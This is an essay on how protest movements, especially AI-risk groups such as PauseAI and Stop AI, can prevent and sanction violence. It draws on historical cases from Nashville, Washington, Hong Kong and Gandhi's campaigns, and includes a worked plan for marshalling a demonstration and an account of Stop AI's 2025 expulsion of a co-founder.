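The protests began over a bill that would have allowed Hong Kong to send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. Organisers said a million people marched against it on 9 June; the police estimated 240,000. Three days later, police fired tear gas and rubber bullets at crowds outside the legislature, and some protesters threw bricks. The government suspended the bill but did not withdraw it. On 1 July protesters broke into the legislature, where one of them painted a message saying the government had taught them that peaceful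 marches were useless.

Both sides used more force as the protests went on. By autumn, small groups of protesters were throwing petrol bombs, wrecking metro stations and beating some of their opponents. Police shot and wounded protesters with live rounds. In November an attacker set fire to a man who was arguing with protesters, and a 70-year-old cleaner died after a brick hit him during a clash between protesters and their opponents. Later that month police besieged protesters inside the Polytechnic University.

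The network could sometimes correct itself. In August, protesters at the airport tied up two men from mainland China, one of them a reporter for the state-run *Global Times*. Other protesters were appalled, apologies circulated online the next day, and a huge rally on 18 August passed peacefully. No leader had ordered this restraint or could prolong it, and clashes resumed within a week. The movement's only sanction was disapproval, which the norm against splitting discouraged people from expressing.

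Nobody could make a deal for the protesters, either. On 4 September the government announced that it would withdraw the bill, which met one of their five demands. But the government had little reason to expect calm in return, because no person or committee could have called off the protests.

Hong Kong's movement had one of Pearlman's three signs of cohesion, a strong consensus on goals, but lacked an accepted leadership and any institution that could bind everyone. Its experience fits the view that consensus alone does not restrain violence, but does not prove it, because police used more force over the same months, and force that protesters considered disproportionate made them more supportive of violence. Despite the violence, voters still supported the movement on 24 November, days into the university siege, when pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils.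 Beijing imposed a sweeping national security law the following June.

### Three ways to organise

Organisers of an open movement can choose among three broad designs. The table shows who holds the important powers in each.

| | One organisation | Federation with a shared rule | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can call an action | Leaders, or local organisers with their approval | Any member group, within the rule | Anyone |
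| Who can stop one | Leaders | The group that called it; the federation can withdraw its name | Nobody, though people can stay away |
| If a leader defects | The others can remove them, but they may found a rival group | The federation can suspend their group | They have no post to lose, and followers may go with them |
| If police arrest a leader | Work may stop unless a deputy is ready | Other groups carry on | Actions continue, perhaps without the people who urged restraint |

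**A single organisation** gives its leaders the clearest power to stop an action. Georgia's opposition leaders used that power in 2003 when they called off a sit-in that might have ended in a fight. This structure depends heavily on the leaders' judgement and gives the police an obvious target. Dissent is also hard to accommodate, because members who lose an argument have to obey or leave.

**A federation** gives local groups more ownership of their actions while keeping a common limit. But the limit may be vague, or nobody may have the power to enforce it quickly. In October 2019, a few Extinction Rebellion members climbed onto trains at Canning Town station in east London during the morning rush hour, although many other members had objected to the plan. Angry passengers dragged them off. The objectors had no way to veto the action, which damaged the whole network's reputation.

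A federation can reduce this risk by making it easier to stop an action than to start one. For example, it could require two member groups to approve any risky action and let any single group suspend it until the others have met. Excessive caution would prevent some good protests, but the groups would probably lose fewer supporters that way than after a disaster that most of them had foreseen.

**An open network** is the hardest to stop by removing its leaders and the quickest to grow, but organisers who want to keep it peaceful can only persuade. Its visible members may also suffer for what hidden ones do. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a British campaign against an animal-testing company, combined lawful public protest with underground factions that used sabotage and violence. According to Ellefsen's study, which Salman and colleagues summarise, the underground threat helped the campaign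 in the short term, but it also led to arrests of organisers, a loss of public support and tighter security at the targets, which together broke up the campaign.

Fast growth makes discipline harder to maintain however a movement is organized. *The dilemma of violence* (RezaeeDaryakenari, 2021) found that moderate growth lowered the risk of violence, while very large growth raised it by overwhelming a movement's capacity to train, monitor and discipline people. The English Defence League, a far-right street movement, recruited indiscriminately and took in football hooligans. They were more violent and less interested in its ideology than other members, and they left when taking part stopped being fun.

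### How AI risk groups are organised

**PauseAI US** is closest to the single-organisation model. Its leaders control volunteers tightly enough to stop most things that might happen in its name. Elmore upheld the group's own rule by expelling the future founders of Stop AI, but this added a more confrontational organisation to the movement.

PauseAI is closest to a federation. National groups such as PauseAI UK have their own leaders and run their own events, but share a name and a central demand. Journalists are unlikely to distinguish one chapter from another, so each chapter's reputation depends on the discipline of the rest. A written procedure for suspending a chapter's use of the name within hours would protect all of them. PauseAI's public chat server is more like an open network, where moderators can remove a post but can't control what its author does elsewhere.

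**Stop AI** is a single small organisation with several co-leaders, and it has outlasted the removal of both founders. Shared leadership makes a group less dependent on any one person. But the co-leaders could deadlock in an emergency, so they would do well to agree that any one of them can cancel an action alone.

Together, these groups form a fragmented movement, no matter how tightly each is run. They have no common leadership, and Stop the AI Race, Pull the Plug and the independent hunger strikers add more people who can act without asking anyone. The groups have no armed wings, and their public disagreements over tactics have been about lobbying, marches and blockades, so the kind of outbidding Pearlman describes is a distant danger. It is easier to imagine a milder version in which groups compete for press coverage by staging ever riskier stunts.

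The Swedish findings suggest that joint planning would help more than a merger. Before their next joint march, PauseAI and Pull the Plug could agree on one rule for everyone and name one person with the authority to end the event. This is more urgent because the movement is growing. If even a small share of the tens of thousands who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 came to a march, most of the crowd would be new to all the groups that called it.

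## Training participants and running a demonstration

Organisers can't train everyone who turns up to an open march, but they can train some people in advance and spread them through the crowd. They can also pick a place, time and tactic that make fights less likely. The best-documented training is the series of workshops James Lawson ran in Nashville before the 1960 sit-ins. Lawson, a Black Methodist divinity student, had gone to prison for refusing to register for the draft during the Korean War and had then studied Gandhi's methods in India.

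### The Nashville workshops

Lawson arrived in January 1958 and began with adults. *The Making of a Movement* (Cornfield, Coley and colleagues, 2021) describes them as mainly clergy and churchgoing women aged 27 to 50. The women had the most say in choosing the target, downtown department stores that sold them clothes but would not let them sit down for a cup of coffee. Lawson suggested sit-ins at the stores' lunch counters. The group then recruited college students, who were free on weekdays and had no jobs to lose, and decided not to recruit from high schools.

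In the autumn of 1959 the students met every week. Lawson taught them the history of nonviolence, from the Hebrew prophets to Thoreau and Gandhi, and a four-step method: investigate the problem, negotiate, take direct action, then follow up. He insisted on "a common discipline", according to Siracusa (2009), an undergraduate thesis that draws on interviews with him. Lawson said that twenty-five people could not demonstrate together if each did as they liked.

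The students then rehearsed being attacked. John Lewis, who was one of them and later became a congressman, described the sessions to fellow activist Julian Bond in an interview published by the University of Virginia. Black and white students sometimes swapped races for the exercise. Those playing the mob poured water on the others, blew smoke in their faces and shouted racist abuse. Lawson adds in the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Rev. James Lawson* (1985) that people might be slapped or knocked down. When students asked about self-defence, he told them that the first step was to stay calm enough to see their options, but he never promised that they would escape injury.

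Accounts differ on how students were taught to protect themselves during an attack. In *Civil Rights, Social Movements, and Domestic Policy*, Clark and Coy (2015) write that students learned to curl up and protect their vital organs. Siracusa quotes Lawson advising them to stay upright and face the attacker, because a person on the ground is easier to hurt. Organisers today should get this advice from a qualified trainer, not from histories of 1960.

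Some students found that they could not take the abuse. Lewis said that they made picket signs or drove people to the sit-ins instead. The role-play was therefore a way to select demonstrators as well as train them.

The students then held a trial in real shops. On 28 November 1959 about a dozen of them bought a few things at Harvey's department store, sat at the lunch counter and asked for service. A week later eight of them did the same at Cain-Sloan. They asked to speak to the manager about the store's policy and left when the staff refused to serve them. Angeline Butler, who had started at Fisk University aged 15, recalled that "when they asked us to leave, we actually left" (Associated Press, *Nashville civil rights veterans see hope for future*, 2021).

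Afterwards they went back to the church and talked about what had happened and how they had felt. Then they acted the scene out again, with worse abuse than they had met downtown. This cycle of trial, discussion and harder rehearsal is probably the easiest part of Lawson's method to copy, since a group can run it in an evening.

The plan changed on 1 February 1960, when four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, began a sit-in that made national news. Some 500 new volunteers crowded into Nashville's First Baptist Church that month, according to Truthout's *A Totally Moral Man*, and there was no time for months of workshops. Lewis and another student, Bernard Lafayette, wrote a list of rules for them. Teach TN History, a site for schoolteachers, reproduces most of it. Demonstrators were not to strike back, curse, laugh out loud, leave their seats without their leader's permission, or block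 entrances and aisles. They were to sit straight, face the counter, report serious injuries to their leader, and refer anyone with questions to the leader.

These rules gave a frightened newcomer specific instructions for the next hour, whereas the Birmingham card three years later contained general promises. The rules also gave every group one person who could make decisions.

The hardest test came on 27 February. After meeting the police chief, Lawson was convinced there would be violence and arrests, so the organisers warned everyone and asked people to join only if they accepted both. More than 300 took part. White attackers knocked students off their stools and kicked them. Clark and Coy write that no student fought back. Police arrested 81 students and none of the attackers, and as they took each group away, another sat down. Lewis remembered 89 arrests and said each of those students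 was carrying a copy of the rules. In May, six stores agreed to desegregate their lunch counters.

### How much the training explains

Nashville's trainees went on to campaigns across the South. *How Movements (Sometimes) Move* (Isaac, Cornfield and Dickerson, 2024) traced them to 18 events and campaigns. Sixteen people from Nashville attended the founding conference of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee in 1960, and Lawson drafted most of the committee's founding statement. In May 1961 white mobs in Alabama attacked the first Freedom Riders, who were testing a ban on segregation in interstate bus stations. The organisers abandoned the ride, and 21 Nashville students volunteered to continue it.

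*Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation* (Isaac, Coley and colleagues, 2016) found that individual activists who had been through the workshops took part in direct action more intensively and for longer, as did those with earlier experience of nonviolent protest. This is useful evidence that training keeps people involved in dangerous work, but the study did not measure whether anyone hit back.

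Even the result on participation has weaknesses. Nobody assigned students to the workshops at random. Cornfield and colleagues found that some had protested before they arrived and others had chosen a college in Nashville for political reasons, so they might have become committed activists without the workshops. Much of the evidence comes from interviews recorded about half a century later. Lawson also co-authored an earlier article in this line of research, *“Movement Schools” and Dialogical Diffusion of Nonviolent Praxis* (Isaac, Cornfield and colleagues, 2012). This gave the researchers rare access to the workshops' designer, but he was hardly a neutral judge of them.

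The strongest reason for doubt is that discipline also held in Atlanta. Bond, who sat in there, told Lewis that organisers had given his group a single instruction: "Don't hit back." Bond knew of no sit-in in the South where a protester had struck back, although most protesters had far less preparation than those in Nashville. Many of those arrested in Nashville on 27 February must also have been recent volunteers who had little more than the list of rules.

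Lewis found this hard to explain, but he thought people were desperate not to embarrass the movement. The tactic may also have helped, since a student sitting at a counter with friends, a leader and a book has fewer chances to join a brawl than someone in a moving crowd. Shared religious teaching probably helped too, and AI protesters can't assume they have it.

No published study appears to compare how often trained and untrained people turn violent at similar protests, so organisers can't estimate from research how much safer training will make a march. Training is still worth a few evenings, because it lets organisers see who loses their temper, and it prepares people for abuse that might otherwise drive them away.

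### Marshals at the March on Washington

Lawson had months to train a small group. Bayard Rustin, who organised the March on Washington in August 1963, had less than three months to prepare for more than 100,000 people, most of whom he would never meet, so he relied on marshals.

The Rustin Center's *Organizing Manuals No. 1 and No. 2*, a summary of the instructions sent to local groups, describes 2,000 specially trained marshals who had their own communications network and were to handle discipline independently of the Washington police. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the marshals were all volunteers and had to restrain both marchers who might discredit the march and spectators who harassed the marchers. The National Park Service's *March on Washington* notes that they trained in nonviolent crowd control.

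A first-hand account in the Chestertown Spy, a local news site in Maryland, explains one of those methods. The writer helped to train a security team led by the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group. The plan was for ten unarmed sections of 50 people each, who would surround any threat with their bodies. They practised this night after night in July and August. Rustin also insisted that the off-duty police officers helping the march leave any assault by right-wing white groups to the Washington police, the FBI and the CORE team.

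Marshals of this kind have little formal power. They can ask someone to stop, stand in the way, gather others around a troublemaker and fetch the police. They depend on the crowd's willingness to listen, so they need to be recognisable and polite, and the crowd needs to know beforehand what they are for. Dividing the work with the police also protects the marshals. They can deal with a marcher carrying a forbidden sign, but a volunteer who tries to arrest an assailant may get hurt or start the fight the organisers feared.

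There were no disturbances, and JD Supra reports that the marshals mostly directed traffic, so the day doesn't show how well they would have handled trouble. Their numbers still give organisers a rough planning figure. There were 2,000 marshals for an expected 100,000 people, or one for every 50. About a quarter of a million came, so the actual ratio was one for every 125.

### Choosing the place, the time and the tactic

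Marshals have less to do if the event gives people little to fight about. Nashville's organisers waited until after Christmas to begin large sit-ins, because disrupting the main shopping season would have angered potential sympathisers. Students wore their Sunday clothes and some brought homework. Organisers did not seat Black and white students of opposite sexes together, because that would have shifted the argument from lunch counters to interracial dating. A modern group would rightly reject that rule, but it still makes sense to leave out whatever would start a second argument.

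On 19 April 1960, someone dynamited the home of the students' lawyer, Z. Alexander Looby, and the organisers had only hours to find an outlet for the community's fury. They chose a silent march to City Hall. About 1,500 people set out and more than 3,000 arrived, and on the steps the mayor conceded that the stores should desegregate their counters. Silence suited the occasion, and it also kept anyone from whipping up the crowd with a chant and let everyone hear instructions.

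Rustin reduced the risks in Washington mainly through logistics. The manuals told people to arrive and leave on the same day and discouraged them from bringing children under 14. *Organizing Manual No. 2* (March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom, 1963) directed every bus straight to the Washington Monument, so that groups would not have to find their way from scattered meeting points. The national office supplied all the placards and banned any others. This was heavy-handed. A movement that wants members to feel they own its protests may prefer to allow home-made signs and check them at the start.

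For a small protest outside an office, the safest spot is usually a wide pavement or square with at least two ways out, in view of the building but far enough from its doors that employees can come and go without pushing through the crowd. It helps to hold the protest in daylight and publish a finishing time, because tired people who don't know when an event ends tend to drift into smaller groups that no marshal is watching. If opponents plan to gather nearby, organisers can ask the police to keep a street between the two crowds, or pick another day.

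Organisers also need to decide in advance when they would move or end the event. If they leave too readily, opponents learn that a few threats can shut down a protest. During the Freedom Rides, the student leader Diane Nash said, "If they stop us with violence, the movement is dead." Yet her Nashville group had left its first test sit-ins as soon as staff asked them to go.

The students who joined the Freedom Rides in 1961 were volunteers who knew they might be killed. People who answer a public invitation to a march, perhaps with their children, have not accepted that risk, so their organisers should give way much sooner. It makes sense to move the crowd if people are being squeezed against a barrier or if a hostile group is approaching. Organisers should end the event if somebody is seriously hurt, if anyone produces a weapon, if a second person joins in violence that marshals have failed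 to stop, or if the crowd can no longer hear instructions.

A demonstration is also easier to end before the police order people to leave. The organisers can then thank everyone, announce the next date and send people off by a route checked in advance. Once officers start to clear the street, people may feel that leaving is a surrender.

### Recent protests in the United States

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects public reports of protests across the United States. Waging Nonviolence's *American Spring?* (2025) gives the consortium's figures for protests against Donald Trump's administration in April and May 2025. The consortium recorded injuries to police at three of the 4,770 events, injuries to participants or property damage at two, and arrests of protesters at 20. It recorded none of these at more than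 99.5 per cent of the events.

These figures are remarkably low for protests that drew well over a million people on their two largest days in April alone. Minor scuffles in small towns may have gone unreported, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. The figures also count events rather than people, so one window broken in a crowd of 50,000 counts the same as one broken in a crowd of 50.

The figures also cannot show whether training made the difference, because the consortium counts what happened at protests and not how people prepared for them. Violence this rare also makes it hard to test the effect of marshals or written pledges. Researchers would probably need many times more protests than the consortium counted in those two months.

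Organisers estimated that more than 5 million people joined over 2,000 No Kings events in mid-June 2025. The *Crowd Counting Consortium* at Harvard's Ash Center ranks the June protests, and a second round in October, among the largest single-day demonstrations in American history. Erica Chenoweth, who co-directs the consortium, said in NPR's *The strategy behind nonviolent protest movement in the U.S.* that the June protests had passed with "very few incidents", though the team was still counting.

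In one of the few incidents, a safety volunteer at the No Kings protest in Salt Lake City fired a gun and killed a bystander. Under the consortium's method, this death counts as one event with an injury, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of severity.

The volunteer may have believed that people were in danger. But anyone who fires into or near a crowd has to identify a threat within seconds and hit nothing else, and even trained police officers often miss. Marshals can usually undo other mistakes, for example by apologising to a man they wrongly suspected because of his heavy bag. CORE's team went unarmed in 1963 even though it expected attacks by people who had bombed homes and churches.

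The death points to failures in both selection and weapons policy. Where people can legally carry guns in public, organisers may be unable to keep armed people away, but they can refuse to make them marshals. The ban on armed marshals should cover legally owned and concealed weapons. Organisers should ask each marshal directly about weapons, since a volunteer may assume that a general request to leave them at home doesn't apply to the safety team. They should also be wary of anyone who wants the role in order to confront attackers. Marshals should be taught that if they see a gun, they should move people away, call the police and leave the armed person alone.

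### A plan for 300 people outside an AI company's office

Suppose an AI risk group expects 300 people on a Saturday afternoon, on a broad pavement across the road from a company's office. The 1963 planning figure of one marshal for every 50 people gives six marshals. Six would be too few, because a single incident would occupy two of them and leave most of the site unwatched. Twelve, or one for every 25 people, is safer. This number comes from counting the places that need a marshal, and no research has tested it.

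| Role | People | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Event lead and deputy | 2 | Decide whether to pause, move or end the event; either can act alone |
| Marshals | 12 | Work in pairs: one at each end of the crowd, one along the kerb, one near the office entrance, two moving through the crowd |
| Liaison | 1 | Talks to the police and the building's security staff |
| First-aiders | 2 | Stay beside the speakers, where people can find them |
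| Observers | 2 | Film incidents and note times, but do not intervene |
| Announcer | 1 | Gives the briefing and every later instruction |

Selection and training start two weeks before the demonstration. At least two organisers should know each marshal personally. The marshals spend an evening rehearsing three scenes: an opponent who shouts in a protester's face, a supporter who threatens an employee, and someone who throws a bottle. They swap roles, discuss what went wrong and try again with a more difficult opponent. Anyone who shouts back or grabs people gets another job, as in Nashville. The liaison tells the police and the building's security staff the time, the place and the lead's phone number.

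The briefing at the start of the demonstration takes three minutes, and the announcer repeats it half an hour later for latecomers. It covers who called the event, when it ends, how to recognise a marshal and which way to leave. It also states the rules as specific actions to avoid: throwing anything, touching anyone, crossing to the doors, and threatening anyone in speech or on a sign. The announcer then asks people to turn to a neighbour and agree what they would do if someone nearby broke a rule. Volunteers hand out cards with the same rules.

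**If someone throws an object**, such as a full plastic bottle that hits the office window, the nearest pair of marshals walks over. One stands between the thrower and the building and quietly asks the thrower to come away from the crowd. The other asks people nearby to take a few steps back, so that the thrower has no audience, and then phones the lead. Neither marshal grabs the thrower. The announcer stops the speeches and says that someone has broken the rules, marshals are dealing with it, and everyone else should stay where they are. A first-aider checks whether anyone is hurt, and an observer writes down the time and what happened.

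Most people in this position will probably stop, and the marshals should then ask them to leave and walk with them to the edge of the site. The marshals respond the same way whether the person is an angry supporter, a drunk passer-by or an undercover agent. If the person refuses to go or throws something else, the liaison points them out to the police, which gives officers a reason not to move against the whole crowd. The event can resume if only one bottle was thrown and no one was hurt. If a second person starts throwing, the lead ends the event.

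Dispersal begins at the advertised time, even if the mood is good. The announcer thanks people, names the next event and asks them to leave by the two agreed routes. A different pair of marshals walks each route as far as the nearest station or main road, and the other marshals stay until the last group has gone. The pair at the office entrance leaves last because employees may be going home at the same time.

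**The review** happens that evening, while people remember the details. Each pair describes anything that nearly went wrong, and the observers' notes settle disagreements about timing. If the lead heard about the bottle four minutes after it hit the window, the group should find out why and act out the scene again with a faster way to pass the message.

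## Enforcing the rule and dealing with a faction that rejects it

Marshals can escort a bottle-thrower away from a protest, but the same person may come to the next planning meeting and argue for throwing more bottles. The group then has to enforce its rule on someone its members know, perhaps a friend or a founder. Some of the most useful research on this problem is about militant groups, whose members also set limits on violence and try to hold one another to them.

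### Five kinds of internal brake

*The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) catalogues how members of three movements limited their own side's violence: jihadists, the British extreme right of the 1990s, and Britain's animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. Animal liberation activists broke into laboratories, destroyed property and intimidated people, but very rarely attacked anyone physically. Their best-known organisation was the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). Anyone could act in its name by following a short list of rules, so it had even less control over its members than a protest movement has.

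The researchers sorted the brakes by the reasoning, or "logic", behind them. Strategic brakes are based on judgments about what works. In the early 1980s, critics of a growing "cult of militancy" argued that only a mass movement could achieve real change. Some activists stopped raiding laboratories in secret and instead invaded them in large groups by day, doing less damage and stealing less.

Moral brakes appeal to what is right. The movement urged activists to take all reasonable care not to harm any living being. After someone used explosive devices in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, readers wrote to movement magazines to express shock and disgust.

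Some brakes work through ego maintenance, meaning that members hold back to protect the group's image of what "people like us" do. Activists compared themselves to Gandhi and King, and their accounts of raids stressed the care they had taken. Busher and colleagues also count penalties for going too far as ego maintenance. For example, when an arson attack on a pub endangered bystanders, the ALF supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to activists awaiting trial.

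Outgroup definition is how members see their opponents. At some hunts, saboteurs and hunt supporters came to know each other well enough to drink in the same pubs, and a few saboteurs accepted lifts home. Saboteurs who did not expect to be beaten had less reason to arrive in large numbers for protection, which made a fight even less likely.

Organisational brakes are built into how a group works. Some of the more radical activists founded a magazine, *Arkangel*, to unite the movement, but moderates repeatedly used it to criticise violent tactics, which helped to keep those tactics unacceptable.

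This typology describes brakes but does not measure their effect. No similar attack followed the pub arson, but it is possible that nobody was planning one. A group with many brakes is also not necessarily at low risk of violence. The researchers note in their summary for CREST that members may be braking harder because others are pushing harder for violence.

### How brakes fail

Outside events can undermine the argument for restraint. The daytime laboratory invasions ended in mass arrests and heavy sentences, and activists went back to secret raids. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) use this case in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* to show how repression can weaken the members who favour milder tactics.

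Many groups also make exceptions to their ban on violence, for example by allowing it as a last resort. This helps leaders keep moderates and radicals together, but it encourages radicals to claim that the exception now applies. Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadist network, had long avoided terrorism at home, partly to protect its freedom to preach. When Islamic State declared a caliphate, members decided that circumstances had changed and embraced greater violence. A rule that allows violence as a last resort would be especially weak in the AI risk movement, since some supporters could see any new model as the last chance to act.

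Other activists redefine the forbidden act or claim that something else matters more. Some animal liberationists said intimidation was not violence, or that their duty to save animals outweighed the rule. Leaders may also lack the authority to punish anyone. The British National Party (BNP), a far-right party, issued a handbook on personal conduct, but its leaders feared that members they disciplined would join a rival.

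People who want to back down may also keep going because they are afraid of looking weak. Late in the campaign against Huntingdon's animal-testing laboratories, when prosecutions had frightened many activists, some were able to endorse milder tactics without admitting fear by talking about winning public support. Organisers can offer people a similar way to back down, since it is easier to drop a plan because "it would hurt the campaign" than because you have lost an argument in front of your friends.

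Busher and colleagues found a lot of braking immediately after an act of violence. Some of it was probably self-protection, since anyone linked to a bombing has good reason to condemn it. But activists did not use devices like those in Bristol again, although some continued to use incendiary ones. The researchers suggest that the reaction at this point helps determine whether an escalation becomes normal, so organisers have reason to respond within hours.

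### Graded sanctions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the arrangements that lasted tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeat offences more heavily. A light penalty corrects people who made a mistake without driving them away. These communities were dealing with overuse of shared resources rather than violence, so her finding supports light penalties for careless talk but not for assault.

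The table sets out six steps that a protest group could use, with a reasonable standard of evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | One member saw or heard a minor breach, such as a violent joke | Someone the person trusts talks to them |
| Warning | A repeated breach, or a clear one that put nobody in danger | Organisers write down the rule, the act and the next penalty |
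| Removal from a role | Specific reasons to doubt the person's judgement or self-control | Organisers take back passwords, funds or a marshal's post |
| Exclusion | A witness, message or admission showing violence, a threat or encouragement of violence | The person loses membership and access to meetings and channels |
| Public separation | Facts the group can support, and a risk that outsiders think the person speaks for it | The group publishes a short statement |
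| Report to police or a threatened target | A credible sign that somebody may get hurt, even without proof | Organisers pass on exact words, names and times |

A group does not have to take these steps in order. A conversation may be enough for a member who makes a joke in bad taste, but if a member describes a plan to attack an office, the group should report it the same day.

For most of the steps, the more a step would harm someone wrongly accused, the stronger the evidence should be. Reporting someone to the police is different, because the seriousness of the danger matters more than how certain organisers are. Suppose they think a remark has a one in 20 chance of being a serious threat. Expelling everyone on such odds would wrong 19 people for each dangerous one. Reporting everyone would put 19 people through an unpleasant conversation with the police, but it might stop the twentieth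 from killing someone. The conversation can itself be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis, particularly where the police carry guns, so the report should mention any sign of illness and whether anyone has seen a weapon.

Weak evidence matters less if the penalty is temporary. Organisers can suspend someone at once, hear their side within a week, and leave the decision to members who were not part of the quarrel. These steps also make it harder for one faction to use the rule to get rid of another.

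### What exclusion costs

Excluding someone protects a group's members, money and reputation. It also ends most of the group's influence over that person, when that influence may be most needed.

The BNP's dealings with Combat 18 are the clearest example in the research. The party set up Combat 18 to protect its activities from attacks by anti-fascists. After winning a council seat in east London in 1993, the party turned to elections, and its leaders banned the group. According to Busher and colleagues, Combat 18 then became more violent as the party's moderates lost influence over it. They regard the ban as an attempt at restraint that arguably backfired, or at least moved the violence elsewhere. Combat 18 later collapsed in internal feuds that included a murder. It was an organised gang of street fighters, so the example is more relevant to expelling a faction than to expelling one angry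 protester.

A person expelled from the group may lose friends, useful work and a sense of mattering, all of which can hold people back from violence. If everyone in the group cuts contact, the only activists still willing to talk to the person may be the most extreme.

But keeping a dangerous member also does harm. Victims leave, other members conclude that the rule is negotiable, and the person keeps access to money and contact lists. Nobody should have to sit in a meeting with someone who assaulted them so that the attacker can be rehabilitated. A group can exclude the person from all its activities and still have one or two volunteers stay in touch, if the person trusts them and they feel safe doing so. The volunteers should tell the person from the start that they will not keep a threat secret.

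Before expelling a whole faction, it helps to find out what each member wants. Some may be committed to violence, while others are frustrated by slow progress or loyal to a friend. Organisers can speak to them separately, offer an ambitious peaceful action, and set a date by which anyone who wants to stay must accept the rule. People who leave peacefully can work under another name. The two groups may still try to outbid each other, but the split will be smaller if only those committed to violence leave.

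### Gandhi's suspension of non-cooperation

A movement's strongest sanction is to call off the whole campaign, which affects everyone in it. Gandhi did this in February 1922 because some supporters of his national campaign had killed people. The campaign, known as the non-cooperation movement, had asked Indians to boycott British courts, schools, elections and cloth. Gandhi was about to add a tax strike in Bardoli, in western India, and had given the viceroy seven days to meet his demands.

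On 4 February, police at Chauri Chaura, a village far away in northern India, fired on a procession of the movement's volunteers and killed three people. The crowd drove the police back into their station and set it on fire. Twenty-two or twenty-three policemen died. A week later, Gandhi persuaded the leaders of the Indian National Congress to suspend the tax strike, processions and the deliberate courting of arrest. He fasted for five days as penance.

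Gandhi accepted that the police had provoked the crowd, but held that nothing could justify killing men who had become defenceless. He also regarded the deaths as a third warning, after riots during his campaign of 1919 and in Bombay in November 1921. He concluded that India was not ready for mass civil disobedience. He wrote to Jawaharlal Nehru, who was in prison, that without the suspension they would have been leading an essentially violent struggle.

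Nehru was angry at the decision. He argued in his autobiography that if a crowd in one remote village could end a national campaign, nonviolence could hardly ever succeed in a country of more than 300 million people. He added that the government could stop any campaign by provoking some violence. Subhas Chandra Bose, another Congress leader, called the retreat a national calamity because public enthusiasm was at its height. The Marxist writer R. Palme Dutt pointed out that the resolution calling off the campaign also told peasants to keep paying rent to their landlords, and he suspected that Congress feared a social revolution as much as violence.

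The government arrested Gandhi in March, and the unrest it had feared did not follow. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison, of which he served about two. Congress split over whether to stand for election to the councils it had been boycotting. The authorities hanged 19 men for the killings. The next comparable national campaign began in 1930.

Those costs were heavy, but going ahead with a tax strike might have been worse. Nehru later admitted that the movement's organisation and discipline had been falling apart despite its apparent strength, and a strike would have brought many more villagers into conflict with the police. Nobody knows whether it would have won concessions or led to more killings like those at Chauri Chaura.

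Gandhi changed his policy before the salt campaign of 1930, announcing that isolated violence would no longer stop civil disobedience. He kept to this when revolutionaries raided armouries in Chittagong that April. For an open movement, this policy is better than automatic suspension, which lets anyone willing to commit violence stop the campaign. The case for stopping is strongest when the movement's own participants were violent and the next action would put more people in the same position. Even then, organisers can postpone that kind of action, continue with others, and announce what has to change before it resumes.

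### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

In November 2025, Stop AI had to use several of these sanctions within a week against Sam Kirchner, a co-founder who had publicly endorsed its rule against violence. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from the group itself. Kirchner did not immediately reply when WIRED asked for comment, and no court has tested the central allegations.

Two of the group's organisers said the quarrel began at a planning meeting on 16 November, over the wording of messages for a demonstration. In its public statement, Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

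Stop AI says it stopped Kirchner from getting the money, told the police about the possible danger and expelled him. It also says he accepted responsibility on the day of the alleged assault and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. Members were last in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The next morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and Kirchner gone, and the group took steps to warn security staff at the major American AI companies.

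Independent records confirm an alarm that Friday. Shortly before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. The company told employees there to stay inside and, when they left, to remove their badges and avoid wearing clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no indication of "active threat activity".

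These records do not establish that Kirchner threatened anyone. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". WIRED reports that in a recording of police radio traffic, an officer or dispatcher said the suspect may have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and, when last in contact with him, had not believed that he had a weapon or could get one. A fear that he might get a weapon could have become a report that he had bought one as people repeated it, but the public evidence does not show whether this happened. Anyone making such a report should write down the exact words they heard and keep them separate from what they fear.

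Stop AI was right to skip the milder steps after an alleged assault. Refusing the money may have been its most useful decision, because it limited what Kirchner could do, whatever his intentions. The timing of the warning to the companies is harder to judge. Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, said members had called the police early in the week and that nothing had come of it. The group warned the companies only after Kirchner disappeared. He had apologised by then, and a leak might have humiliated him. But the group already feared for the companies' employees, and a confidential warning on the Monday would have given security staff four more days to prepare.

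In its public statement, Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions, asked him to let members know he was safe, and told him that, as far as they knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". A commenter under a repost of WIRED's report objected that his time working on AI issues had to be over, but a group can bar someone from its work for good and still want him to come home. City Journal, though it blames such communities for raising the moral stakes, praised the group for publicising the disappearance and alerting the police.

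Hall spent more than two weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys. He feared that Kirchner might hurt himself or others, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, Goldman reported. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes Kaufmyn asking Kirchner, on a livestream outside City Hall, to get in touch. None of these reports connects Kirchner with an attack. No one can tell whether the expulsion contributed to his disappearance or removed him from a position in which he could have done harm.

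Stop AI's account of its founders has since become less clear. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN report by Duffy, quotes the group as saying in April 2026 that it had removed both founders after "provocative statements regarding violence". But Gazetteer SF called the other founder, Guido Reichstadter, "currently affiliated" with Stop AI, and he spoke at the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. A group that announces a sanction should say whether it has removed someone from a post or excluded them from its events.

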